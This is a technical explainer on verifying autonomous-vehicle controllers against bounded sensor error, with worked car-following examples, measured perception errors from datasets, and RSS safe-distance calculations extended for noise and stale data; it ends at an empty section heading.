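# Verifying autonomous-vehicle controllers against bounded sensor noise and perturbation

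## What it means to verify a controller that sees other cars imperfectly

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for at least part of a journey. The *controller* is the part of that software that turns sensed information into commands. It uses estimates of where the surrounding vehicles are and how fast they are moving. These estimates are always somewhat wrong, because sensors measure inexactly and their readings are slightly old by the time the controller uses them. Robustness verification means trying to prove that the car stays safe for every sensor error up to a stated size. It draws on control theory and formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs and machines.

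### The loop, in one example

One car follows another down a straight road. Sensors on the rear car (cameras, radar, or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, and perception software turns the data into a few estimates, such as the gap to the car in front. The controller uses these estimates to choose a command, the engine and brakes carry it out, the gap changes, and the sensors measure the new gap. Engineers call this cycle the *closed loop*. Nobody can judge a sensor error on its own, because the error changes the command, which changes the real gap, which changes the next reading.

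The *state*, x, is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one instant, here the positions and speeds of the two cars. A *signal* is a function that gives a value for every moment from time zero onwards, and a *trajectory* is the signal that the state traces during one run. With perfect sensing a controller k would compute the command k(x), and the cars would move according to ẋ = F(x, k(x)), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state and F is a model of how the vehicles respond. A real controller has only an estimate. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the estimate as x + e, the true state plus an error. The value of e at any moment is unknown, but it lies in a known set, and its size never exceeds a bound ε. The closed loop then becomes

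ẋ = F(x, k(x + e)), with |e| ≤ ε at every moment.

This is *bounded noise*: a limit on how large the error can get, and no statement about how likely each value is.

A small case is easy enough to work by hand. Suppose the front car holds a constant speed, which the rear car's controller has exactly, and the controller aims for a gap of 20 m. It sets its own speed to the leader's speed, plus 0.5 m/s for every metre by which the estimated gap exceeds 20. Suppose also that each car's estimated position may be off by ε = 0.5 m. The gap is the difference of two positions, so its error can reach 2ε, or 1 m: this happens when the estimate puts the front car half a metre too far forward and the rear car half a metre too far back. (A radar that measures the gap directly makes one error, and its bound needs no doubling.)

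Write g for the true gap and e for the error in the estimated gap. Then

ġ = −0.5 (g − 20) − 0.5 e.

If the gap starts at 20 m, g − 20 is a weighted sum of all past errors, in which older errors count for less and the weights add up to 1 − exp(−0.5t). That total is always below one, so the gap stays between 19 and 21 m for every one of the uncountably many possible histories of sensor error within the bound.

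The worst sequence of errors is a constant one. If the estimated gap is always 1 m too long, the rear car creeps forward until the true gap is almost 19 m and the estimate is almost 20 m. Random errors do much less harm. If both position errors take new, independent values every tenth of a second, uniformly distributed between −0.5 and +0.5 m, they mostly cancel, and the gap varies with a standard deviation of only about 6 cm. An engineer could simulate this controller with random noise for a long time and never come close to the true limit.

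The choice between bounded and random noise affects what a proof can guarantee. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study the same car-following task with Gaussian measurement noise and a perception system that can lose the leading car at random moments. Their theorem bounds the long-run *average* of the squared deviation from the desired gap and speed. This is useful for comfort and stability, but Gaussian errors have no maximum size, and a bound on the average still allows a rare large deviation. Yan and colleagues also note that their framework leaves out perception bias, the error that does the most damage in the worked case.

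Gaussian noise has another weakness as a model of learned perception. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) rejects it because the errors depend on the state and vary with distance from the training data. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also lets the spread of the error vary with the state. This variation is a problem for a fixed ε too, because a single bound has to be large enough for the worst situation the car will meet, so it is larger than necessary everywhere else. Dean and colleagues let ε depend on the current measurement partly for this reason.

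### Robust safety of a signal

The worked case had one controller and one equation, but a more general definition starts from signals. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, define a *position signal* f as a function that gives the two road coordinates of every car at every moment. The distance between two signals at a given moment is the largest difference in any coordinate of any car. The *neighbourhood* of f, written B_ε(f), contains every position signal f′ that stays within ε of f at all times. It can be pictured as a tube of radius ε around each car's path.

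Roohi and colleagues then take a driving policy, in their case a version of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules under which a car must brake once the gap falls below a computed safe distance. A signal f is *ε-robustly safe* under the policy if

f obeys the policy ⇒ no f′ in B_ε(f) contains a collision.

"Obeys the policy" includes the condition that no two cars start out dangerously close. It helps to read f as the traffic according to the sensors and f′ as the real traffic. A car can only ensure that the sensed situation obeys the policy, and the definition requires that no real situation within ε of the sensed one is a crash.

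For two cars in line, the signal f is safe against every error in its neighbourhood exactly when the gap between the cars stays above 2ε at all times. This is because moving the rear car forward by ε and the front car back by ε shrinks the gap by 2ε and still gives a signal in the neighbourhood. Roohi and colleagues treat cars as points and count a collision only when two positions coincide. Real cars have length, so if positions refer to the centres of two 4.5 m cars and ε is 0.5 m, the centres have to stay more than 5.5 m apart.

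A policy is ε-robustly safe when the same ε works for every signal. It is *robustly safe* when every signal has some positive ε that works, which may differ from one signal to the next. The first definition requires that "there is an ε such that for every f", and the second only that "for every f there is an ε". For example, a policy might permit one run in which the cars come within 1 m of each other, another in which they come within 10 cm, another within 1 cm, and so on without end. Each run has a little room to spare, so the policy is robustly safe, but no sensor is accurate enough for all of them. A controller that uses a sensor with a known error therefore needs to be ε-robustly safe for an ε that covers that error.

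The definition bounds only errors in position. Two signals can stay within half a metre of each other while their speeds differ greatly, so a controller that uses speed estimates needs a separate bound on speed error. The definition also uses a single f for all cars, whereas in traffic each automated car has its own estimate of the scene. The policy accounts for delay separately by allowing an observation to be out of date by up to a fixed response time.

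Safety alone is also too weak a requirement. Roohi and colleagues point out that a policy no behaviour can satisfy is safe by default, so they also require *liveness*, which they define to mean only that the policy can be followed. They call this a minimum, because a policy that keeps every car parked would still be both safe and live, and they suggest further conditions, such as that every car eventually passes any given point on the road. They published this work as a challenge to toolmakers, since none of the automatic verification tools they looked at could express robustness in this sense.

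### Proof against testing

Testing runs the car, or a simulation of it, in chosen cases, while verification covers every case in a set. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) describes industrial practice as mostly simulation and testing, which can reveal unwanted behaviour but cannot cover every possible scenario and so gives no formal guarantee. Falsification deliberately searches for an input that makes the system fail, but finding none does not prove the system correct (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*).

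Test driving is a poor substitute for verification. Roohi and colleagues repeat a calculation from the original proposal for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which found that showing a rate of one fatality per billion hours takes about a billion hours of data, or 1,000 people driving around the clock for 114 years. After any change to the software, however small, the data must be collected again.

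Testing, unlike proof, involves contact with the real machine. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, rate formal methods best on scenario coverage and worst on realism, and road tests worst on coverage and best on realism. The scores are their own judgement, but they are well founded, because formal methods scale badly and people therefore apply them to simplified models. Testing can also pursue goals that a yes-or-no proof does not address. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, lists finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure.

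Most computer verification uses the *reachable set*, all the states the system can be in at a given time over all allowed starting states, noise and disturbances. In the worked case, the reachable gaps all lie between 19 and 21 m. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Verification* explains that checking the planned path alone is not enough, because the path may be safe if the car follows it perfectly while some deviation from it ends in a lane departure or a crash. Althoff and colleagues explain that for many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given state is reachable. The tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. If the over-approximation contains no collision, the reachable set contains none either.

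A method that works this way is *sound*, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe, provided the model and the noise bound hold. The price is false alarms. Suppose a tool returned gaps of 12 to 28 m for the worked case. That is loose, but it still proves safety. Had it returned −3 to 43 m, it would have proved nothing about a car that is in fact perfectly safe. An analysis that often ends up like this is *conservative*. (Some of the literature, Althoff and colleagues included, uses the word in a kinder sense, for any method that covers all possible behaviours.)

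### What every certificate assumes

A proof shows that a model has a property. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) states that if the model has the property and the assumptions also hold for a particular vehicle in its surroundings, then the vehicle has the property. For a car following another, there are three assumptions to check.

The 19 m floor in the worked case depends on a gap error of at most 1 m, and one longer period with a 3 m error breaks it. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time safety. Of their labels for these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. The difference is partly because papers sometimes include perception in a larger model, but Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it. They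 also object to worst-case bounds given alone, because a reader cannot tell how often real conditions exceed them.

The vehicle model in the worked case let the rear car change speed instantly, which no car can do. Yan and colleagues use a better model, in which the command sets the acceleration, but it still omits tyres and brake lag. Althoff and colleagues describe one remedy, conformance checking, in which engineers record the real system's behaviour and widen the model until it contains everything they recorded. The widened model may still miss behaviour they did not record.

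The guarantee depends on the assumption that the car ahead holds its speed. If that car brakes from 30 m/s at 6 m/s² and the controller keeps using its old speed, the gap closes in about 3.3 seconds, even if the controller measures the gap perfectly. Published guarantees depend on similar assumptions. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that uses reachable sets to check driving decisions from a large language model, guarantees freedom from collision only when other road users behave in line with the assumed traffic rules and models. An industry standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022, gives a minimum set of "reasonably foreseeable" behaviours for developers to consider. But IEEE's working group on behavioural safety puts perception errors outside its scope, so a developer who follows the standard still needs another source for the error bound ε.

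### Kinds of evidence

No single method shows both that ε is the right bound on sensor error and that the car is safe under that bound. The available evidence divides roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Measurements of sensor error | How large is ε for this sensor, at this range, in this weather? |
| Mathematical proofs | Does a driving rule prevent collisions for every error and delay within the bounds? |
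| Simulations extended to nearby runs | How far around one simulated run does the verdict still hold? |
| Computed reachable sets | Can the car get into an unsafe state within a given time? |
| Bounds on neural networks | How far can the command move when the inputs move by at most ε? |
| Sampling | How often does the car fail under a given distribution of errors, and which errors cause it? |
| Monitoring on the road | Is the car safe now, given readings that may be off by ε? |
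| Crash and recall records | What has gone wrong in traffic, including causes that nobody modelled? |

In principle, results about perception and control can be combined through assumptions and guarantees, where the perception team guarantees an error below ε and the control team assumes it. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, but they consider how to combine results from different techniques an open question. For example, if measurements show errors below half a metre in 99% of frames, but a proof assumes that errors are always below half a metre, the proof's conclusion is not guaranteed to hold. It is not obvious that the two results justify even 99% confidence, because the bad frames may come in a row.

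## How far sensed positions of other vehicles lie from their true positions

Whether half a metre is a fair value for ε depends on the sensor, the distance, the weather, and how the software processes the raw reading before it reaches the controller. Each processing step adds its own error.

### From the reading to the controller

Radar and lidar measure distance from the echo of their own signal. *Continuous-time Radar-inertial Odometry for Automotive Radars* (2022) gives the range accuracy of its car radars as 0.5 m or 1% of the distance, whichever is larger, which is 1 m for a car 100 m ahead. An ordinary camera doesn't measure distance, so software has to infer it from the image, and the estimated position is usually least accurate along the line of sight.

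An error in the measured direction shifts a car's sensed position sideways by the distance to the car times the tangent of the error. At 100 m, an error of 0.1° shifts it by 0.17 m. The same radars have an angular accuracy of 1°, which corresponds to 1.75 m at that distance, enough to make a car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane appear to be on the lane marking.

Software that combines several sensors needs each one's position and orientation. An error in the assumed mounting angle adds the same angle error to every reading. *MambaFusion* (2026), which presents a detector that combines cameras with lidar, treats a drift of 0.5° as realistic. That drift moves the sensed position of a vehicle 100 m away by 0.87 m. In the paper's tests, turning the cameras by 0.5° and shifting them by 5 cm lowered the overall detection score from 73.2 to 70.8 out of 100. A module that learns to realign the two sensors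 roughly halved that drop.

The positions discussed so far are relative to the sensing car. To put the other car on a map, or to compare its position with one received by radio, the software combines the relative position with the sensing car's own estimated position and heading, which adds the errors in those estimates. *Landmark-based Vehicle Self-Localization Using Automotive Polarimetric Radars* (2024) found larger self-localization errors along the road than across it, because lane boundaries fix the car's sideways position but few landmarks help fix its position along the road. Basic car-following with on-board sensors avoids this step because the controller needs only the gap between the cars.

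Next, the detector fits a box to whatever part of the vehicle is visible, which is often only the rear. *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023), which describes the software of an autonomous racing car, compared detections of a rival car with the position from the rival's own satellite receiver. At 10 to 25 m the average error along the track was −3.40 m, almost exactly the distance between the rival's rear, which the detector reported, and the antenna on top of the car. This does little harm when a following car's controller needs the distance to the rear bumper and interprets the measurement that way. An overtaking car's controller needs the position of the other vehicle's front, and the box may end metres short of it.

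Raw lidar and radar points can also lie beyond the side of the vehicle that faces the sensor. *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors* (Berthold, Forkel and Maehlisch, 2026) describes lidar pulses that passed through a car's windows and returned from the door pillar on the far side. Radar waves entered the plastic cargo box of a delivery van, where repeated reflections can produce detections far beyond the van.

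A tracker then joins successive detections into a smooth path and estimates speed. Most trackers predict the next position from the current speed, so they lag little when a vehicle moves steadily but more when it brakes. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the tracker's speed estimate is 0.3 s behind, the estimated speed is 1.8 m/s too high and a position extrapolated over those 0.3 s is 0.27 m too far ahead, both of which make the situation look safer than it is.

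Sensed positions can also be out of date. The lidar that Berthold and colleagues used completes ten scans a second, so a scan can be 100 ms old before it is replaced, and a car at 30 m/s moves 3 m in that time. MambaFusion takes about another 75 ms to process each frame on a data-centre processor. If two cars travel in the same direction at equal speed, the gap between them stays constant, and old data cause little error as long as the software uses both positions from the same moment. If they approach each other at 30 m/s each, the gap shrinks by 6 m in 100 ms. When every reading has an accurate time stamp, the software can extrapolate each car's position by assuming constant speed, and braking at 6 m/s² then adds only 3 cm of error over 100 ms.

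A worst-case analysis adds these errors. A range error of up to 1 m, a box error of up to 0.5 m and a lag of up to 0.27 m give a bound of 1.77 m. If the same three numbers were standard deviations of independent errors, the combined standard deviation would be 1.15 m, because independent errors partly cancel.

### Measured errors

Measuring a sensor's position error requires a more accurate reference, usually RTK (real-time kinematic) positioning, in which a satellite receiver gets corrections from a fixed station nearby. Berthold and colleagues put an RTK unit on each of seven target vehicles and on the sensing car. The manufacturer states that each unit is accurate to 1 cm and 0.03° in perfect conditions, but the position of one car relative to another includes the errors of both units. Berthold and colleagues also scanned every vehicle in 3D, so users can compare each radar or lidar point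 with the actual bodywork.

Position error is harder to measure on open roads. In *Beyond the Proving Ground*, Cellina, Kriston and colleagues (2026) checked whether a production car's assisted lane changes respect the legal minimum distance to a car coming up behind. They made 27 attempts on a French motorway at 100 to 130 km/h, with trigger distances of 20 to 60 m, and measured the gap with a commercial lidar tracking system. Compared with RTK, the lidar measurements had a standard deviation of 0.83 m for position and 1.40 km/h for speed. But both cars had a full RTK solution at the same time in only 2.3% of the data, so those figures describe only a small part of the drive. The noise also affected the verdict, since only three of the six lane changes that appeared to break the distance rule did so by more than three standard deviations.

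Position errors grow with distance, and they grow faster for coarse sensors. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) compared roadside lidars using two detection programs. With a 32-beam lidar, the average position error for cars at 40 to 60 m was 0.98 m with one program and 0.84 m with the other. With a 16-beam lidar, the errors were already 0.77 and 0.72 m at 20 to 40 m, where the programs found only 17% and 5% of the cars. An average over so few cars is weak evidence of the sensor's typical error. Detections also fell with distance in *Training a Fast Object Detector for LiDAR Range Images* (2019), in which a car with a 32-beam lidar drove with a reference vehicle. The detector found the vehicle in 97.0% of 663 frames in the nearest distance band, 80.9% of 1,053 in the middle one and 25.3% of 293 in the farthest.

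Fixed sensors can be more accurate. *Extraction and Assessment of Naturalistic Human Driving Trajectories* (2020) compared a roadside camera and radar with differential GPS and found maximum errors below 0.5 m in one direction out to 110 m, and below 0.2 m in the other out to 130 m. The GPS reference was accurate to about 0.2 m, so the smaller figure is at the limit of what the experiment could resolve.

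The racing car's errors were much larger. Within 100 m, they reached about 10.4 m along the track and 4.4 m across it. Beyond 100 m, they reached 98 m, because only radar covered that range and the tracking filter diverged on the banked track. Few road cars will meet those conditions.

The position a car broadcasts in vehicle-to-vehicle messages depends on its own satellite receiver. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) varied the satellite error and merged the messages with on-board sensing. As the error grew, the merged positions became less accurate, but the share of vehicles detected hardly changed, because a vehicle counted as detected if its merged position was within 5 m of the true one. In the companion study *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), this share stayed around 98% at every distance when there were no errors, but noisy sensing led the software to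 match messages to the wrong vehicles and create ghost vehicles. Both studies set the satellite error themselves, so they show how it affects the system but not how large it is in real traffic.

### What public benchmarks score

Most published figures for position error come from public datasets. The best known is nuScenes, which has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Its paper, *nuScenes* (2019), defines the *average translation error* as the average horizontal distance between the centres of the detected and true boxes, counting only detections within 2 m of a true object. The validation set contains 150 of the scenes, with roughly 122,000 labelled objects in range, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026).

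The results in *SimPB++* (2026) show that current camera-only detectors are off by about half a metre by this measure. Systems with lidar are off by about a quarter of a metre. *RLG-TPV* (2026) lists an older system, CRN, that combines cameras with radar.

| System | Sensors | Test | Average translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MambaFusion* | Cameras and lidar | nuScenes test set | 0.248 m |
| CRN, as listed in *RLG-TPV* | Cameras and radar | nuScenes validation set | 0.487 m |
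| *SimPB++* | Cameras | nuScenes validation set | 0.490 m |
| *SimPB++* | Cameras | Argoverse 2, out to 150 m | 0.732 m |

The figures average over several kinds of object, including pedestrians, so none of them is the error for cars alone. The MambaFusion result also needs some caution because the complete system has an error of 0.618 m in the paper's own experiments on the validation set, and the paper does not explain the difference. Rival systems that use cameras and lidar have errors between 0.245 and 0.306 m on the test set, so the lower MambaFusion figure is at least consistent with theirs.

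None of these numbers can serve as ε. The average error can be 0.25 m even if almost a quarter of the detections are more than 1 m off. It can also never exceed 2 m, because detections with larger errors are counted as misses and left out of the average. *CAM3DNet* (2026) reports camera results on the Waymo Open Dataset with the standard metrics, which allow even more error along the line of sight, the direction that matters for following.

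Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* that Waymo's software produced the dataset's trajectories offline, using frames from both before and after each moment. A controller on the road has no future frames, so estimating its sensor noise from these smooth trajectories will give too small a value.

### Constant offsets and random errors

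The measurement standard ISO 5725 splits accuracy into *trueness*, how close the average of many readings is to the true value, and *precision*, how close repeated readings are to each other. A tilted sensor has poor trueness, and a jittery one has poor precision. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) builds the same split into its simulated sensors:

measured distance = true distance + sensor error + reading error.

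The sensor error covers mounting and calibration drift and affects all readings from that sensor, while the reading error is random. The simulation treats angle errors the same way.

Averaging repeated readings reduces only the random part of the error. Cellina and colleagues measured a precision of 0.83 m. If successive errors were independent, averaging 25 readings would reduce this to 0.17 m but leave a constant offset of 1 m unchanged. Successive errors are rarely independent, so the real gain is smaller. In the car-following example with a 20 m target gap, a constant error was also the one that pushed the car closest to its limit.

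Zhang and colleagues filmed robotaxis in Phoenix from a helicopter and checked 60 travel distances by hand. The errors along the road had a mean of 0.28 m and a standard deviation of 1.08 m. To get the error in the spacing between two vehicles, they subtract one such error from another, which cancels the shared 0.28 m offset but raises the standard deviation to 1.52 m. An offset cancels only if both positions contain it. If one position comes from the car's own receiver and the other from a radio message, each has its own offset, and the two may add.

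*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) separates perception error into random jumps, measurement noise and a bias, of which only the bias is bounded.

### Missed and phantom vehicles

A detector can also miss a car completely or report one that does not exist, and neither failure can be measured as a position error in metres. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) sorts lidar detections by distance. A false detection has no corresponding real car, so for these the study had to use the distance to the detected box.

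According to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), a large position error can count as both a missed object and a phantom, depending on how the evaluation pairs detections with real objects. The pairing limit is 2 m for the nuScenes translation error and 5 m in the two vehicle-to-vehicle studies. A car placed 3 m from its true position is therefore a miss plus a phantom under the 2 m limit, but an ordinary position error under the 5 m limit. A published ε means little without this limit, because a strict enough limit excludes large errors and makes any detector look precise.

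*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) ranked the errors of several detectors on nuScenes by the braking they would make necessary. Between 70% and 84% of missed objects fell in the safe range, as did 76% to 93% of phantom objects when ranked by how much they would slow the car. Each detector still had several hundred misses in the most severe class. That count is an upper limit because the method ignores lanes, and about 90% of the critical misses of cars involved vehicles outside the autonomous vehicle's own path.

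Briefly losing detection of the vehicle directly ahead can cause a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) made the lead vehicle disappear from perception for more than 0.4 s in highway-following runs, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new vehicle. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and a car at 30 m/s covers 18 m in that time. The disappearances were caused by deliberate attacks, so the 27.3% figure does not estimate how often such collisions happen in normal driving.

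### Models of perception error fitted to data

A *perception error model* replaces the sensors and perception software in a simulation. It takes the true positions of all objects and returns the positions the real system would probably have produced. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted one by replaying nuScenes recordings through the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and comparing its output with the nuScenes labels. They allowed a detected object to be matched with a labelled one up to 10 m away.

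They divide the surroundings into cells 10 m deep and 30° wide, and each cell into four levels of visibility. Each combination of cell and visibility level has seven parameters. Two give the probability that the system detects an object in the current frame, depending on whether it detected the object in the previous frame. The other five are the two averages, two spreads and correlation of a Gaussian error in range and angle. Range error is a ratio, so the same parameter values shift a distant car by more metres than a nearby one. Since some cells contain little data, the fit pulls each cell's values towards those of its neighbours.

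The dependence on the previous frame matters because it makes misses come in runs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the system processes two frames a second, and that from one frame to the next a detected car stays detected with probability 0.95 and a missed car stays missed with probability 0.8. The system then misses the car 20% of the time, and an average miss lasts five frames, or 2.5 s. If the system instead missed the car in each frame independently with probability 0.2, an average miss would last about 0.6 s.

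Piazzoni and colleagues then ran Apollo in simulation with models of different sensor sets, 500 times per combination. The camera-only version came within 1 m of a slow vehicle ahead in 61.6% of runs, and within 1 m of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2%. The lidar version never came that close to either. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model did, and Piazzoni and colleagues traced the failures to the camera model's large position errors.

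The model starts from real objects, so it never generates detections of objects that do not exist (phantoms), and its Gaussian errors represent rare large errors poorly. *EMPERROR* (2024) criticises earlier models for omitting phantoms and duplicate detections, and trains a neural network to imitate a particular detector in the context of the whole scene. The network reproduced that detector's position and speed errors better than Gaussian models did. Turlej (2023), in *Real-Time Generation of Safe Trajectories for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, uses a simpler method, with separate models for limited range and occlusion, misses, phantoms and errors in the estimated state. All of these are tools for simulation. Piazzoni and colleagues accept that fully validating a model fitted to real data would need physical tests.

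### Is the noise bounded?

A single bound on position error is hard to defend for all conditions. Rain changes the lidar signal through droplets in the air and water on the road. A distant car returns fewer points. In *AevaScenes* (2026), a lidar dataset, modern detectors scored around 0.9 out of 1 on objects with more than 500 points, roughly 0.25 to 0.45 on objects with 20 to 50, and almost zero on objects with five or fewer. Occlusion also removes points, and can start within one frame when a lorry pulls across.

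The errors also have heavy tails, meaning that large ones occur more often than a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the data would predict. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) describes this for satellite positioning, where the centre of the distribution can look Gaussian. Suppose 99% of errors come from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 m and 1% from one with a standard deviation of 3 m. The overall standard deviation is 0.42 m. Under a Gaussian with that spread, an error larger than 1.5 m would occur about once in 2,500 readings, but under the mixture it occurs about once in 160. At ten independent readings a second, that is about every 16 seconds instead of every four minutes.

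Engineers can choose ε in several ways. They can use the accuracy on the data sheet, although such figures often describe typical errors rather than the largest ones. They can use the largest error in a test, but if 1,000 independent readings all stay below some value, the true rate of larger errors could still be 0.3%, or one every half minute at ten readings a second. They can use a multiple of the standard deviation. Cellina and colleagues used three, which would give 2.5 m for their lidar. Satellite navigation engineers use *overbounding*, in which they choose a wider distribution whose tails lie above those of the real errors and use it to determine how rarely an error will exceed a given size. Statistical methods can also use data to derive a bound that holds with a stated probability. Engineers can also start from the consequences of an error. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated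 Driving* uses about 1 m as the position error that typically puts a vehicle in the wrong lane, and presents a monitor to catch errors of that size.

A hard bound on sensing error needs no probability model, so it can cover constant offsets, slow drift and errors that depend on each other, all of which break the usual assumption of independent Gaussian noise. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* uses a set of possible errors that need not be centred on zero, so the set can include a known offset. The paper assumes that errors stay within this set, and only near the operating point around which the training images were collected. The experiments used a small indoor-type robot platform with a camera, so they provide little evidence about a car at motorway speed.

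The argument against a fixed error bound is that large errors occasionally occur. A bound wide enough for the racing car's worst error within 100 m would add 10.4 m to every following gap, and one that covered the 98 m outliers would rule out following altogether. With a tighter bound, the proof does not apply when sensor errors are largest. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities instead. It gives camera, lidar and radio positions each a Gaussian error with its own offset, partly because radio messages arrive late, and its controller limits the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Its success rate was 12.7% better on average than that of a standard controller. But the worst cases are calculated from the assumed Gaussian, so this method is also undermined if large errors are more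 common than a Gaussian predicts.

The measurements best support a bound ε on position error that grows with distance and applies to vehicles the system is already tracking, in clear view, within a stated range and in stated weather. Missed vehicles need a separate assumption about how long a vehicle can go undetected. For the controller in the highway-following attacks, that limit would have to be about 0.4 s or less.

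## Proofs that a following distance stays safe under noise and delay

If sensor error is bounded, an engineer can calculate how much extra following distance a car needs. The calculation starts from the distance that would be safe with perfect sensors. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rule set that Roohi and colleagues used as their driving policy, derives this distance from a worst case.

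### The safe distance with perfect sensors

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines a gap as safe if the cars don't touch even when the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The definition assumes that the rear car may speed up during its response time ρ and then brakes only gently.

During the response time the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², where v_r is its speed and a its highest acceleration, and it reaches the speed v_r + a·ρ. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. The rear car therefore covers another (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b_min, where b_min is the gentlest braking the rules allow it. The front car, with speed v_f and hardest braking b_max, covers v_f²/2b_max. The gap at the start has to make up the difference:

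d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max,

or zero if this comes out negative.

The formula compares only the two cars' stopping points, so the proof must also rule out a collision before they stop. Because the front car brakes harder, once the two speeds are equal the rear car stays faster until it stops. The gap can only grow until the speeds are equal and can only shrink afterward, so it is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

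Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 m while it responds, reaches 31 m/s, and needs another 31²/8 = 120.1 m to stop. The front car needs 30²/16 = 56.25 m. The safe distance is 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 = 79.1 m, or about 2.6 seconds of driving at 30 m/s.

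A safe gap at one moment doesn't guarantee safety later, so RSS adds a rule for when the gap falls below d_min. For the next ρ seconds the rear car may accelerate by at most a, and after that it must brake by at least b_min until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not start while the gap is too short. The proof is by induction over the episodes in which this rule applies. Each episode begins when the gap has just reached d_min, which is enough for the prescribed response to avoid a collision, and ends with a safe gap or a stopped car. The next episode begins under the same condition, so no episode contains a crash.

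Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the safety of this rule with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. They also proved that d_min is the minimum safe distance. If the cars start any closer, some behaviour that the rules allow ends in a collision. Because d_min includes no margin for sensor error, the error has to be added to it.

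The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the distance grows by 11.3 m. If the rear car manages only 3 m/s² instead of 4, perhaps on a wet road, it grows by 40 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that setting no limit on the front car's braking (b_max) would mean treating every car ahead as if it stood still. The safe distance in the example would then be 135.4 m, and they say such distances would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values.

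### The same distance with noise and old data

The safe distance grows with the rear car's speed and the response time, and it shrinks as the front car's speed rises. A controller with bounded sensor errors should therefore assume the shortest gap, the lowest front-car speed and the highest rear-car speed consistent with its readings.

| Imperfection | Change in the calculation | Extra distance |
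|---|---|---|
| Gap reading off by up to 1 m | The true gap may be 1 m shorter | 1.0 m |
| Front car's speed off by up to 1 m/s | 29²/16 = 52.6 m replaces 56.25 m | 3.7 m |
| Data 0.1 s old | Response time of 0.6 s: 18 + 0.36 + 121.7 m replaces 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 m | 4.7 m |

The extra distances add up exactly, because the front car's speed and the response time appear in different terms. The controller has to keep 88.5 m instead of 79.1 m. A 1 m/s error in the rear car's speed would add about another 8.4 m, more than the same error in the front car's speed would. A 1 m/s error is realistic for a sensed vehicle, at about 2.6 standard deviations of the speed error in Cellina and colleagues' motorway tests.

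Old data lengthen the response time because the controller detects a short gap 0.1 s late. If it keeps 79.1 m without allowing for this delay, the gap is 4.7 m too short, and in the worst case the rear car hits the stopped front car at about 6 m/s (22 km/h).

Adding 0.1 s to ρ works only under two conditions. First, the gap and both speeds must be measured at the same moment. If the rear car's own position is 0.1 s older than the front car's, the gap appears 3 m too long at 30 m/s. Second, the rear car must keep its acceleration below 2 m/s² at all times, because it detects that the gap is too short 0.1 s late. The original rule limits acceleration only once the gap is too short.

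### What went wrong when the rules were formalised

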